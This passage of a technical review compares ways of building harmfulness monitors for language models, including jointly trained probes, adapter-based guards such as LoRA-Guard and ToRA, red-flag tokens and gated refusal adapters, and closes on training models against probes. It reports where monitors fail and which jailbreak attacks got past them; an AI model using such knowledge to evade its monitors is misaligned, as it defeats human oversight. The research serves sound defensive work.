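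Their result holds when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. If the frozen features lack the information the detector needs, as may be true of the narrative attacks, fine-tuning has less to distort and more to gain. The experiments also updated all the weights of image classifiers. A low rank limits how much an adapter can change, but it doesn't rule out damage. In a review, Alderete and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Shuttleworth and colleagues in which adapters matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on text classification. The adapters added new directions to the weights, nearly at right angles to the existing ones, and these caused the model to forget.

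However, training many parameters doesn't always make detection worse. One layer of Llama-3-8B has about 218 million weights, eight times as many as the RR-sized adapters that the commenter's baseline would use. Cunningham and colleagues retrained up to sixteen layers of a larger model without making detection clearly worse. The number of parameters in the detector probably matters less than what it learns from its training data.

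### Detectors that need not generate text

If a model serves only as a detector, training can change its activations freely because its ability to generate text doesn't need to be preserved. Such models show how well adapters can work without that constraint, and where they fail.

Alderete and colleagues trained a small encoder and a small decoder, of about 400 million parameters each, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The decoder reads text from left to right, as a chat model does, while the encoder can use the whole prompt at every position. They trained each model on 29,095 prompts, either with adapters or by full fine-tuning, and repeated the training with 15 seeds. The decoder with adapters and a classification head is in effect a jointly trained probe without a retention loss, although its head is a small neural network rather than a linear layer.

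The table shows results in percent at the learning rates that Alderete and colleagues fixed in advance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on harmful prompts and the accuracy on harmless prompts, so chance is 50%. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, half of them adversarial. The last row shows results for Ministral 3 8B, a general-purpose model that received instructions but no training for this task.

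| Detector | Balanced accuracy, familiar data | Balanced accuracy, WildJailbreak | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, adapters and head | 78.0 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning and head | 80.8 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Encoder, adapters and head | 82.6 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning and head | 84.6 | 69.6 | 27.1 |
| Prompted 8B model | 76.8 | 77.7 | 2.6 |

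Every trained detector beat the prompted model on familiar data and lost to it on WildJailbreak. The decoder with adapters was only slightly better than chance there, and it flagged most of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. A different threshold would not solve this, because the trained detectors were also worse than the 8B model at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones on all three safety datasets from other sources.

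The prompted model is about twenty times larger and may have seen the test prompts during training. The experiment has no frozen-activation probe on the same small models, so we can't tell whether the adapters caused the failures. The results do show that a detector like a jointly trained probe can look adequate on data similar to its training data but be close to useless on other data.

The comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning depended on the learning rate. On the encoder, adapters trailed full fine-tuning by 2.06 points at the rates fixed in advance. After Alderete and colleagues ran the same learning-rate search for both methods, adapters led by 0.37 points, within the margin they had preset for a tie. In the search, the adapters' validation accuracy was between 86% and 87% at the lower rates and 68% at the highest. Too high a learning rate could therefore be enough to explain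 why Roger's LoRA-based classifier did worse than a linear probe.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained all the weights of an encoder with 395 million parameters, along with three linear heads to detect harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. Its average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 82.9. A guard model with over a billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before classifying scored 82.05. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful examples, while the reasoning model caught only 10.1%.

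Na's results also weaken the worry that the encoder overfits by memorising individual labels. Randomly corrupting 30% of the training labels lowered its F1 only from 83.0 to 80.6, so it had not simply memorised them, at least in a single pass through the data. The test does not measure whether the encoder learned the style of the dataset, which is a different failure.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a classifier that reads a model's activations with two small text classifiers fine-tuned to detect hidden instructions in prompts. One text classifier caught none of the harmful requests, at a false positive rate of 4.2%. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The activation classifier caught 64.7% of harmful requests and 59.5% of jailbreaks, at a false positive rate of 3.7%. A guard model trained to detect harmful requests caught 97.4% of them but only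 28.9% of jailbreaks, at a false positive rate of 3.0%. The detectors had different training data, and each did best on the kind of attack its training had covered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using frozen activations. A fair comparison of joint training with a frozen-activation probe would need the same training data for both.

### Does a retention loss make the detector generalise better?

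A retention loss is meant to preserve the model's ability to generate text, but it might also help the detector generalize. If it keeps the features that the model uses to write, it could stop the adapters from replacing them with features that only work on the training set. Roger similarly suggested that a loss of this kind might have helped his classifier.

The closest evidence comes from reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers usually build one by adding a linear head to a language model and training both together, so it has the same structure as a jointly trained probe. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) addresses the concern that a new, randomly initialized head distorts the pretrained features. It proposes keeping the model's original output head and continuing to train it to generate text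 from the same activations.

The total loss is the same weighted average as in joint training, but the reward loss replaces the probe loss, and a text-generation loss with weight $\alpha$ serves as the retention loss. The reward models were more accurate on preference data from other sources, which supports Roger's suspicion. But the researchers could choose $\alpha$ only to improve the scores, because a reward model doesn't have to write text for users. In joint training, the best weight for the detector may be too small to protect the model's text, or a weight large enough to protect the text may keep the detector from improving.

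A retention loss applied only to ordinary conversations does nothing to preserve the features that appear only in harmful text, which are the ones a detector most needs for unfamiliar attacks. A KL penalty may also fail to stop an adapter from amplifying a word cue, since it penalises only changes that affect next-token predictions. In the hallucination experiment, a stronger KL penalty slightly lowered AUROC, but the test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts, where a regulariser has the least chance to help.

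Alderete and colleagues have some evidence from harmfulness detection itself. They trained the decoder to write a one-word verdict and then a one-sentence explanation. Because the verdict came first, the explanation could help only during training. With adapters, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.7% on familiar data and from 55.7% to 69.0% on WildJailbreak. The detector also flagged fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts, down from 66.0% to 29.1%.

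To find out why the explanations helped, they then replaced them with other text. Using the same fixed sentence after every verdict did not improve accuracy. The model learned that sentence within a few hundred steps, after which it provided almost no further training signal. Explanations taken at random from other prompts, regardless of label, kept 42% of the gain and reduced the share of OR-Bench prompts flagged to 44.3%. These explanations contained no information about the prompt they followed, so part of the benefit seems to come just from having to generate varied text.

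This result makes it more plausible that a text loss can improve a harmfulness detector. But the explanations taught the model to write something new, so the result doesn't test a retention loss. Part of the gain may also be due to a poor learning rate in the version without explanations, which improved by 1.67 points when the learning rate was halved.

The form of the score could also matter. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares a linear head with a reward calculated from the probabilities the language model assigns to an answer's tokens. Both can use the same model, data and loss. The linear head usually generalised better, especially when the test answers were worded differently, because the probability-based reward relied more on particular tokens. This favours a separate probe. However, Alderete and colleagues found almost no difference on familiar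 data between a classification head and a verdict written as a word, so the linear head may only have an advantage over rewards that depend on every token of an answer.

### A warning token as the detector

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained adapters so that the same model writes text and detects harm in it without a separate probe. They trained the model to produce a previously unused token from its vocabulary during a harmful answer. The operator can monitor the token's probability and remove the token before the user sees the text.

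The method is closely related to a jointly trained probe at the last layer. The red flag token's row in the unembedding matrix acts like the weights $w$ of a linear probe, because the model multiplies it by the last activation to get the token's raw score. Unlike a probe's score, the red flag token's probability reduces what is left for ordinary words, because all token probabilities must add up to one.

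The training loss has three parts. A cross-entropy term with a weight of 3 raises the probability of the red flag at positions in a harmful answer. A KL penalty with a weight of 8 keeps the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original model's, and another with a weight of 1 does the same for the rest of a harmful answer after the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues used rank-128 adapters on three models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters.

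A defence counted as successful if the model refused or if the probability of the red flag rose above a threshold, 0.01 for Mistral and 0.001 for Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5. On 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, the adapted models stopped nearly all attacks that wrote the start of the model's answer or sampled many answers to get a harmful one. Scores on MMLU and two sets of science questions stayed almost the same. An attack that removes the model's internal signal for refusal failed against Llama but succeeded against the other two. In conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, the red flag worked as well after many harmless turns as at the start, although training had used only single exchanges.

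Xhonneux and colleagues also tested whether the adapter interferes with a skill the model learns separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics, which raised its score on GSM8K from 24.1% to 61.0%. The fine-tuned model scored 62.2% with the red flag adapter added and 59.4% with the adapter applied twice. Applying the adapter once therefore did no measurable damage on this test.

These results show that one set of weights can write text and detect harm in it without an obvious loss of capability. They are weaker evidence about how well the detector works. The success rate counts refusals, and the original models already refused many prompts, so it doesn't measure the red flag alone. The harmless test set had only 159 prompts, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false positive rate as high as 1.9%, about forty times the rate at which Anthropic's later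 system flagged production traffic. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the red flag with other ways of training the model, but not with a probe on the original model's activations, so the experiment can't show whether detection needed the adapters.

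## Can the adapter be kept out of the text the model generates?

Yes, a side-path adapter can be kept out of the generated text because it is active only while the system computes the harmfulness score. The developer then needs no retention loss, but the simplest version requires a second pass over the text. The adapter in *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) reuses most of the original model's computation, which cuts the slowdown to about 3.5% per token for a small model serving one user.

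### Why the score takes extra computation

An attention block computes a key and a value for every token. The keys determine how much a later token draws on each earlier one, and the values are the information it draws. Leaving out normalisation, token $j$ has

$$k_j = W_K h_j,\qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

where $h_j$ is its activation on entering the block. Keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the system stores them in a cache instead of computing them again for every new token.

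An adapter in an earlier layer changes $h_j$, so the adapted model computes keys and values that differ from those cached during generation, even in a block without an adapter. To score the text, the system can either run all of it through the adapted model again or run the original and adapted models side by side, with a cache for each.

A second key-value cache takes far more memory than the adapters. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At two bytes per number, that is 128 KiB per token, or 1 GiB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Ten million adapter parameters take 20 MB.

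The mismatch in keys and values starts at the lowest adapted layer, so a developer can reduce the extra work by adapting only the upper layers. A branch of retrained final layers takes little extra compute for the same reason. An adapter in the last feed-forward block causes no mismatch, because the model computes no keys or values after it, but such an adapter can only rework features that have already reached the last layer.

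### LoRA-Guard

Elesedy and colleagues designed LoRA-Guard for devices such as phones, where a second language model may not fit in memory. They divide the chat model into an embedding $\phi$, a stack of layers $f$ and an output head $h_{\mathrm{chat}}$. The guard path uses the same embedding and the same layers, but with the adapters on ($f'$), and it has its own linear head:

$$\text{chat: } h_{\mathrm{chat}}(f(\phi(x)))\qquad \text{guard: } h_{\mathrm{guard}}(f'(\phi(x)))$$

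The guard path can score the prompt before the model answers, and score the prompt and answer together afterwards. The guard head returns one score for overall harm and one for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories.

Elesedy and colleagues froze the chat model and trained the adapters and the head together on 24,672 prompt-response pairs. Half of the loss came from the overall label and half from the categories. The adapters change only the matrices that compute keys and queries (the vectors compared with earlier tokens' keys), but the keys computed with the adapters still differ from the cached ones, starting at the first layer.

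The adapters and head add about 3 million parameters to a chat model with 1 billion and 10 million to one with 8 billion, which is 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the separate guard models in the comparison have. They don't save computation, because each check still runs the text through all of the chat model's layers. A check is faster than generating the text, since the model can process existing tokens in parallel. Checking every token as the model writes it would take much more computation.

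On BeaverTails, the 8B version of LoRA-Guard caught 88% of harmful pairs with a false positive rate of 15%. Meta's 8B Llama Guard 3 caught 52% with a false positive rate of 3%, but it wasn't trained on this dataset's definition of harm. A fairer comparison is with an older Llama Guard fully fine-tuned on BeaverTails. Its F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.88 for LoRA-Guard, and its false positive rate was lower, at 10%. These two detectors used different splits of the data, so they were probably about equally good.

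LoRA-Guard did worse on data from other sources. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, it caught 56% of the harmful ones and flagged 51% of the harmless ones, which is barely better than chance. Elesedy and colleagues blame the low bar for calling something unsafe in BeaverTails. However, precision, recall and the false positive rate together determine what share of a test set is harmful, and for this set that share is about 61% based on Llama Guard 3's figures but about 82% based on LoRA-Guard's. The false positive rate of 51% may therefore be wrong.

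Elesedy and colleagues also report that the adapters improved detection compared with training only the output head, which would be a probe on the frozen model's last-layer activations. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed for the second pass, or has used the switch to change the model's answer.

### ToRA

Zibakhsh and colleagues built ToRA to check each token as the model generates it. When a GPU serves a single user, reading all the model's weights from memory for each new token takes much longer than the calculations. ToRA relies on this, because the GPU can use each loaded weight for a second calculation in little extra time.

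The ToRA experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. The lower half of the model runs once per token, then the computation splits into two paths. One continues with the original weights and produces the next-token probabilities. The other has rank-8 adapters in the feed-forward blocks of the top 14 layers and ends in a small neural network that scores the prompt and the response for harm. The adapters and this network train together, without a retention loss term.

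The adapted path also needs keys and values for the earlier tokens. It takes them from the original model's cache and computes its own query, key and value only for the current token. If primes mark the adapted path, the attention output for token $t$ is

$$o'_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q'_t\,[K_{<t};\,k'_t]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{<t};\,v'_t]$$

where $K_{<t}$ and $V_{<t}$ are the cached keys and values and $d$ is the length of a key. The system then discards $k'_t$ and $v'_t$. The cache still doesn't match the adapted path, but the adapters train with the same mixture of original and adapted values, so they learn to work with it.

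A drawback is that the adapted path can't reuse its own computations from earlier tokens, only the original model's keys and values. This made little difference in a test on complete responses, where average F1 was 81.4% with the shared cache and 81.2% with a separate one. Zibakhsh and colleagues didn't repeat the test on partial responses, where accumulating evidence might matter more.

They compared ToRA with SingProbe, a frozen-activation probe that reads three layers, and with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model of the same size as the chat model. The 5% and 1% settings use thresholds that flag at most 5% and 1% of harmless validation responses, respectively.

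| Measure | SingProbe | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, responses (%) | 77.6 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| Average F1, prompts (%) | 83.0 | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| Harmful responses caught, 5% setting (%) | 71.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Harmful responses caught, 1% setting (%) | 48.5 | 59.5 | 61.0 |
| Median delay, 5% setting (tokens) | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Other harmless responses flagged, 5% setting (%) | 4.8 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
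| Added time per token, 2,000-token context (%) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 85.9 |
| Added memory, 8,000-token context (MiB) | 6.3 | 9.3 | 2,049 |

ToRA was about as accurate as the guard model and slowed generation from 336 to 325 tokens per second, while the guard model slowed it to 181. ToRA's lead over SingProbe is less certain. At the 5% setting, ToRA flagged 8.3% of harmless responses from BeaverTails and SingProbe flagged 4.8%, so ToRA may catch more harmful content partly because it flags more overall. The test may also have favored ToRA, because the harmful responses came from the Qwen team's test set and ToRA had learned where harmful content begins from the Qwen guard model. On a test set from SingProbe's developers, SingProbe had the higher AUROC, at 0.986 against 0.928.

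Zibakhsh and colleagues measured what the adapters contribute by training an MLP probe on SingProbe's three layers, with the same data and labels as ToRA. Its average F1 was 72.5% on responses and 81.3% on prompts, compared with 81.5% and 86.7% for ToRA. This is better evidence for adapters than the experiments with retrained final layers, because both detectors had the same training data and the simpler one wasn't linear. But SingProbe reached 77.6% on responses with the same three layers and its own training data, so a frozen-activation probe can probably do better than the MLP probe did. The adapters also had no retention loss to limit them, so a merged adapter might keep less of the gain.

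Labels within the response mattered even more. When Zibakhsh and colleagues labelled only the last token of each response, ToRA caught 19.9% of harmful responses at the 5% setting. When they also labelled 128 other positions, it caught 83.5%, although F1 on complete responses hardly changed. A detector can therefore classify complete responses well but be of little use for stopping harmful ones early.

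Keeping the original weights doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers can slightly change the result, and running the detector can change that order. Zibakhsh and colleagues wrote GPU code that keeps the order the same whether or not the detector is running. The outputs were identical bit for bit, except for rounding differences when they used an automatic compiler.

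The low overhead also depends on this code. With standard software, running the two paths separately added about 51% to the time per token, and running them as a batch added 15% to 21%. ToRA also needs 41% more arithmetic at a context of 4,000 tokens. One user's GPU has spare capacity for this, but a chat service that processes many conversations at once may not, and Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may shrink there. They measured accuracy only on the 0.6B model, and for a 1.7B model they measured the slowdown with an untrained adapter.

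### Adapters that a detector switches on

With LoRA-Guard or ToRA, the operator decides what to do about a high score. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the score to switch on an adapter that redirects the answer. It is designed for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A linear probe computes the score from the last layer's activation before each new token. If the score exceeds 0.8, an adapter in the middle five layers switches on for the next eight tokens. Each further score above 0.8 restarts the count.

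Unlike the adapter in joint training, the adapter in this design doesn't help with detection. Ma and colleagues first train the probe on the frozen model, and then train the adapter to write a short transition, such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe continuation.

While the gate is closed, the next token's probabilities are exactly what the original model would compute from the same text, because only the original weights determine them. But if the gate opens for eight tokens and closes again, the original model continues from text it might never have generated. An answer is sure to match the original model's only if the gate stays closed throughout.

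Even rare false alarms can therefore affect many answers. If the gate opened by mistake on one token in 10,000, independently each time, it would open at least once in about 5% of 500-token answers. Since the adapter has learned only to switch from answering to refusing, it could insert the start of a refusal into a harmless answer.

Ma and colleagues compared the gated adapter with the same adapter left on all the time. On Qwen3.5-9B, the gated version raised the average over five safety benchmarks from 86.6 to 88.9, while the average over three general benchmarks fell only from 67.9 to 67.6. The always-on version reached 89.4 on safety, but its general average fell to 60.4.

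Some individual scores changed more than the averages. On Qwen3.5-2B, one general benchmark rose from 64.4 to 73.4 and another fell from 70.8 to 66.1. The model always chose its most likely token, so these scores would have stayed nearly the same if the gate had remained closed. The gate must therefore have opened fairly often on harmless tasks.

Ma and colleagues don't give a false positive rate for ordinary use. They report that 3.9% to 8.0% of the gate's activations were mistakes, but this is a share of activations, measured on mostly risky prompts. In another test, they paired safe and unsafe beginnings of answers to the same prompts. The probe had a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.920, which implies that it flagged about 12% of the safe beginnings. The safe beginnings were refusals or redirections, where switching on the adapter does little harm.

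They measured speed on only 20 harmful examples. The gated system gave shorter answers but took 8.9 seconds per example, compared with 7.5 for the original model. Its throughput fell from 32.7 to 20.5 tokens per second, partly because it spread the time for fixed steps, such as processing the image, over fewer tokens.

The earlier *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a gate to redact text. Low-rank adapters produce a harmfulness signal from the model's activations, and a high signal turns on redaction. A small transformer then scores each token, and the system replaces those it rates harmful with a marker. The model still receives the original token as context for the next one, so a false alarm hides a word without changing what the model generates afterward.

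The adapter signal seems useful, because F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 when Mei and colleagues replaced it with an MLP, and to 0.65 when they removed it. But Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 41.0 to 39.6 with the system on. If the weights are unchanged, mistaken redactions are the most likely cause. It is also unclear how much computation the system adds, because Mei and colleagues write that they never apply the adapters to the model's weights, but their training algorithm does apply them.

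### Activated LoRA

Activated LoRA is a simpler way to reduce the computation a side path requires, because it adapts only the end of the text. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect and correct harmful answers. The original model processes the conversation as usual. The system then appends a fixed sequence of tokens that activates the adapter, which changes the weights only for the tokens that follow. Earlier tokens can't depend on later ones, so the adapter can reuse their cached keys and values without recomputing them.

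Suppose a conversation has 2,000 tokens and the activating sequence has ten. To compute the score, an ordinary side-path adapter has to process all 2,010 tokens, while an activated one processes only the ten. The time saved is smaller than this ratio suggests, because even a short pass has to read all the weights. Greenewald and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and, according to Campbell and colleagues, found that activated adapters ran up to 30 times faster than ordinary ones when generating short outputs. That speedup is not relative to a model with no detector.

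In Campbell and colleagues' system, one activated adapter with a classification head sorts the answer into one of six types of harm, and a second adapter, trained for that type, rewrites it. If the classifier finds no harm, the system returns the original answer unchanged. The classifier's F1 was above 80%.

The method suits checks at particular points better than checks on every token, since each check needs its own activating sequence. Adding a ten-token sequence after every 100 tokens would make the model process 10% more tokens, and harmful text could run for up to 100 tokens before the next check. The system must also discard the sequence's keys and values after each check, or they would influence the rest of the answer.

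### What each design costs to run

A side path protects the text better than a merged adapter but needs more arithmetic. For a single user, the extra arithmetic hardly matters, as ToRA's speed shows. A merged adapter might still suit a busy service with no spare computing capacity, if the retention loss protects the text well enough.

The unmarked figures in the table are comparable with each other because they all come from Zibakhsh and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-0.6B. Of these, the added time was measured at a context of 2,000 tokens, the added memory at 8,000 tokens, and the median delay at the 5% setting. Figures marked † come from other models or tasks and are not comparable. The win rate is from hallucination detection.

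| Design | Effect on generation | Extra computation | Extra memory | Delay before a flag | Updating the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-activation probe | None | 1.6% more time per token | 6.3 MiB | 7 tokens | Easy: retrain only the probe |
| Merged adapter | Changes the text; 52.8% win rate against the original with a KL weight of 0.5† | Only the probe | Only the probe | Can score every token; no measurement for harmful content | Harder: the chat model changes too, so its capability needs new tests |
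| Side-path adapter, second pass (LoRA-Guard) | None | A second pass over the text | 10 million parameters for an 8B model†, plus a temporary cache | Until the prompt or answer is complete | Replace the adapter and head; the text is unaffected |
| Side-path adapter, shared cache (ToRA) | None | 3.5% more time per token | 9.3 MiB | 5 tokens | Replace the adapter and head; the text is unaffected |
| Side-path adapter, activated LoRA | None, if the system discards the extra keys and values | A few tokens per check; up to 30 times faster than an ordinary adapter† | The adapter and a few cache entries | Until the next check | Replace the adapter and head; the text is unaffected |
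| Separate guard model | None | 85.9% more time per token | 2,049 MiB | 7 tokens | Easy: independent of the chat model |

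## Does joint training reveal what the model represents, or change it?

Joint training can reveal what the model represents or change it, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which happened. If a probe trained on the frozen model's activations detects harmful content, those activations must already contain something that tracks harm. The same accuracy from a jointly trained probe shows only that the adapted model can compute the label, because the adapter may have learned the distinction during training. A few extra tests can help distinguish the two cases.

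### What a probe's accuracy implies

The argument from a frozen-activation probe has three premises:

1. The model's weights stay fixed, so its activations are the same as they would be without the probe.
2. The probe predicts the label on new text well above chance.
3. The probe is too simple to work out the label by itself.

If all three premises hold, the activations track the label in a form that a simple probe can read. The third premise is needed because activations preserve nearly everything about the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information. Such a probe would itself be a harmfulness classifier.

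Joint training breaks the first premise, because the adapter changes the activations to fit the labels. It usually breaks the third as well, because the adapter and the probe together have millions of trainable numbers. The result is then compatible with several explanations:

- A simple probe could already read the signal, and the adapter did little.
- The signal was weak or nonlinear, and the adapter made it easier to read.
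- An earlier layer computed the signal, but a later one discarded it before it reached the probe.
- The model did not draw this distinction at all, and the adapter learned it from the labels.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. Accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate the two, because before training, an ability the model has but doesn't show looks the same as one it lacks.

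Even a frozen-activation probe may detect something that merely accompanies harm, like the vocabulary cues that Maruyama and Pace found. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), researchers trained models on synthetic text and varied how often a concept occurred together with the label of the model's main task. When the activations did not contain the concept, a probe for it scored about 50%, or chance, if the concept and label were uncorrelated, but its accuracy rose as the correlation increased. A harmfulness probe could similarly detect refusal instead of harm, since a model that refuses most harmful requests also has a refusal signal on most harmful prompts.

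### Tests that separate the cases

The table lists four tests and what their results would suggest.

| Test | The original model probably had the signal if | The adapter probably added it if |
|---|---|---|
| Fit new probes on the original activations, at several layers | One of them nearly matches the jointly trained probe | All of them do much worse, even when carefully tuned |
| Switch the adapter off but keep the jointly trained probe | AUROC barely falls | AUROC falls a lot, and refitting the probe doesn't restore it |
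| Compare the weights of the jointly trained probe with those of a frozen-activation probe | They are as similar as the weights of two frozen-activation probes | They are much less similar than that |
| Replace the adapter with one constant vector per layer and refit the probe | The gain remains, including on unfamiliar kinds of harm | The gain disappears |

Fitting new probes is the most useful test, and published results already allow a rough version of it. For hallucinated entities on Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.854 when trained on frozen activations and 0.894 when trained jointly with adapters. The frozen-activation probe achieved about nine tenths of the jointly trained probe's margin over chance, so most of what the jointly trained probe detects was readable before training. Any of the other explanations could account for the remaining tenth.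 Failing to find the signal is weaker evidence than finding it, because a different layer or a better probe might still have found it.

Switching the adapter off can cause the opposite error, making the original model appear to lack information it has. The probe's weights are fitted to the adapted activations, so the probe may fail on the original ones even if they contain the same information in different directions. The probe therefore needs refitting before the developer attributes the drop to the adapter's absence. The developer can also measure AUROC instead of accuracy at a fixed threshold. If the adapter lowers every score by the same amount, accuracy can fall sharply while the ranking of harmful and harmless text stays the same.

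Comparing probe weights requires a baseline, because many directions can separate the same two classes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained ten probes on the same layer of the same frozen model, each on a different set of 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.25. A similarity of 0.25 between a jointly trained probe and one trained on the frozen model's activations would therefore not show that the adapter had changed anything. Comparing the two probes' scores on the same texts may be more informative.

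The constant-vector test comes from research on adapting models to tasks, not from probing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split the change a low-rank adapter makes to the activations into an average over all inputs and a remainder that depends on the input. Across 18 language models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the average accounted for 83% of the squared size of the change. They then trained a simpler adapter that adds the same vector to every activation in a layer, with a different vector for each layer. Its mean accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 adapter and 62.0% for the unadapted models. They conclude that the original models already had the ability and only needed to be shifted into the right state.

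For a probe, the push has to come from an earlier layer. Adding a constant vector $c$ at the probe's own layer gives

$$w\cdot(h+c)+b = (w\cdot h+b)+w\cdot c$$

so every score changes by the same amount and AUROC stays where it was. A constant added lower down can affect texts differently, because the layers in between combine it with each text's own activations. If this were enough to produce the gain from joint training, then the frozen layers would be doing the work of distinguishing harmful text from harmless text.

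But success with a constant vector doesn't by itself prove that the model already had the ability. Gröger and colleagues also trained the vector on arbitrary rules, such as a lookup table that assigns words to other words, and it did as well as the low-rank adapter. The vector must have stored the table, since the model couldn't have known it. They therefore count an ability as already present only if the constant vector works on inputs that were not in the training data. For harmfulness, a developer could leave entire categories of harm out of the training data and test on those.

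### Training on random labels

Hewitt and Liang designed another check, the control task, which measures how easily a probe can learn an arbitrary rule. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

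| Frozen-activation probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large network also learns random tags almost as well, so its part-of-speech accuracy is poor evidence about what the model represents. Making the hidden layer much smaller made the networks more selective, but dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, did not reliably do so.

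A similar control for harmfulness would label each word in the vocabulary "harmful" or "harmless" at random and train the detector to predict these labels token by token. Shuffling the labels of whole texts would show only whether the detector can memorise its training examples. Its accuracy on new texts would be at chance whatever its capacity, because there would be no rule to learn.

If adapters and a probe learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, they could have learned harmfulness from scratch, though this wouldn't prove they did. Their accuracy on harmful content would then reveal little about the original model. If they failed on random labels but learned harmfulness quickly from the same amount of data, the pretrained model probably contributed something. Nobody seems to have published this test for a jointly trained harmfulness probe. I expect it would show low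 selectivity, because the adapters and probe together have many more trainable parameters than Hewitt and Liang's networks.

Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained parameters solves them about as well as possible, so they are much simpler than a real language task. Recognising harm, for example, depends on context, which a table of words ignores. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags fell substantially when researchers replaced the trained language model with a randomly initialised one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. This suggests also running joint training on a randomly initialised model. If the detector did nearly as well there, it would not have needed anything the original model had learned.

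### Whether the model uses the signal

None of these tests shows that the model uses the information to generate text. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers added a property to training sentences at random, which made it useless for the model's task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies that remove a readable property from the activations and check whether the model's predictions change. Some found that the model relies on the features probes identify, while others found that it often doesn't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and testing it by intervening on the activations.

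In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, researchers added a harmfulness direction to the activations while models processed harmless instructions, and the models classified the instructions as harmful. Adding a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models classified the instructions as harmful. The harmfulness direction therefore affects the models' behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

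A developer could try the same with a jointly trained probe by adding its weights $w$ to the original model's activations. If the original model then treated harmless requests as harmful, the probe would have found a direction that the model already used. The adapted model would be a less informative test, because the adapter may have made the model use this direction.

An operator who only wants to block harmful text doesn't need the model to use the signal the probe detects. Whether the model uses it matters for stronger claims, such as that the model knew its answer was harmful. A jointly trained probe is weak evidence for such a claim, particularly since jointly trained probes for hallucinated entities also worked on text written by other models.

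### Training with a probe and against one

Researchers also train models against a probe to change what the models write, penalising activations that the probe scores as harmful. Joint training instead rewards activations that make harm easy to recognise. Both methods send a gradient from the probe into low-rank adapters, and both often add a KL penalty.

Let $z = w\cdot h+b$ be the probe's raw score, with positive values meaning harmful. Joint training updates the adapters $\theta$ and the probe to reduce the same loss:

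$$\min_{\theta,w,b}\ -y\ln\sigma(z)-(1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(z))$$

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a loss for the adapters that has no label in it. It is zero only when the probe confidently rates the token harmless:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max(0,\,1+z)$$

Between these updates, the probe can train on labelled text to separate the classes again. With $y$ now equal to 1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, its loss is

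$$\min_{w,b}\ \max(0,\,1-yz)$$

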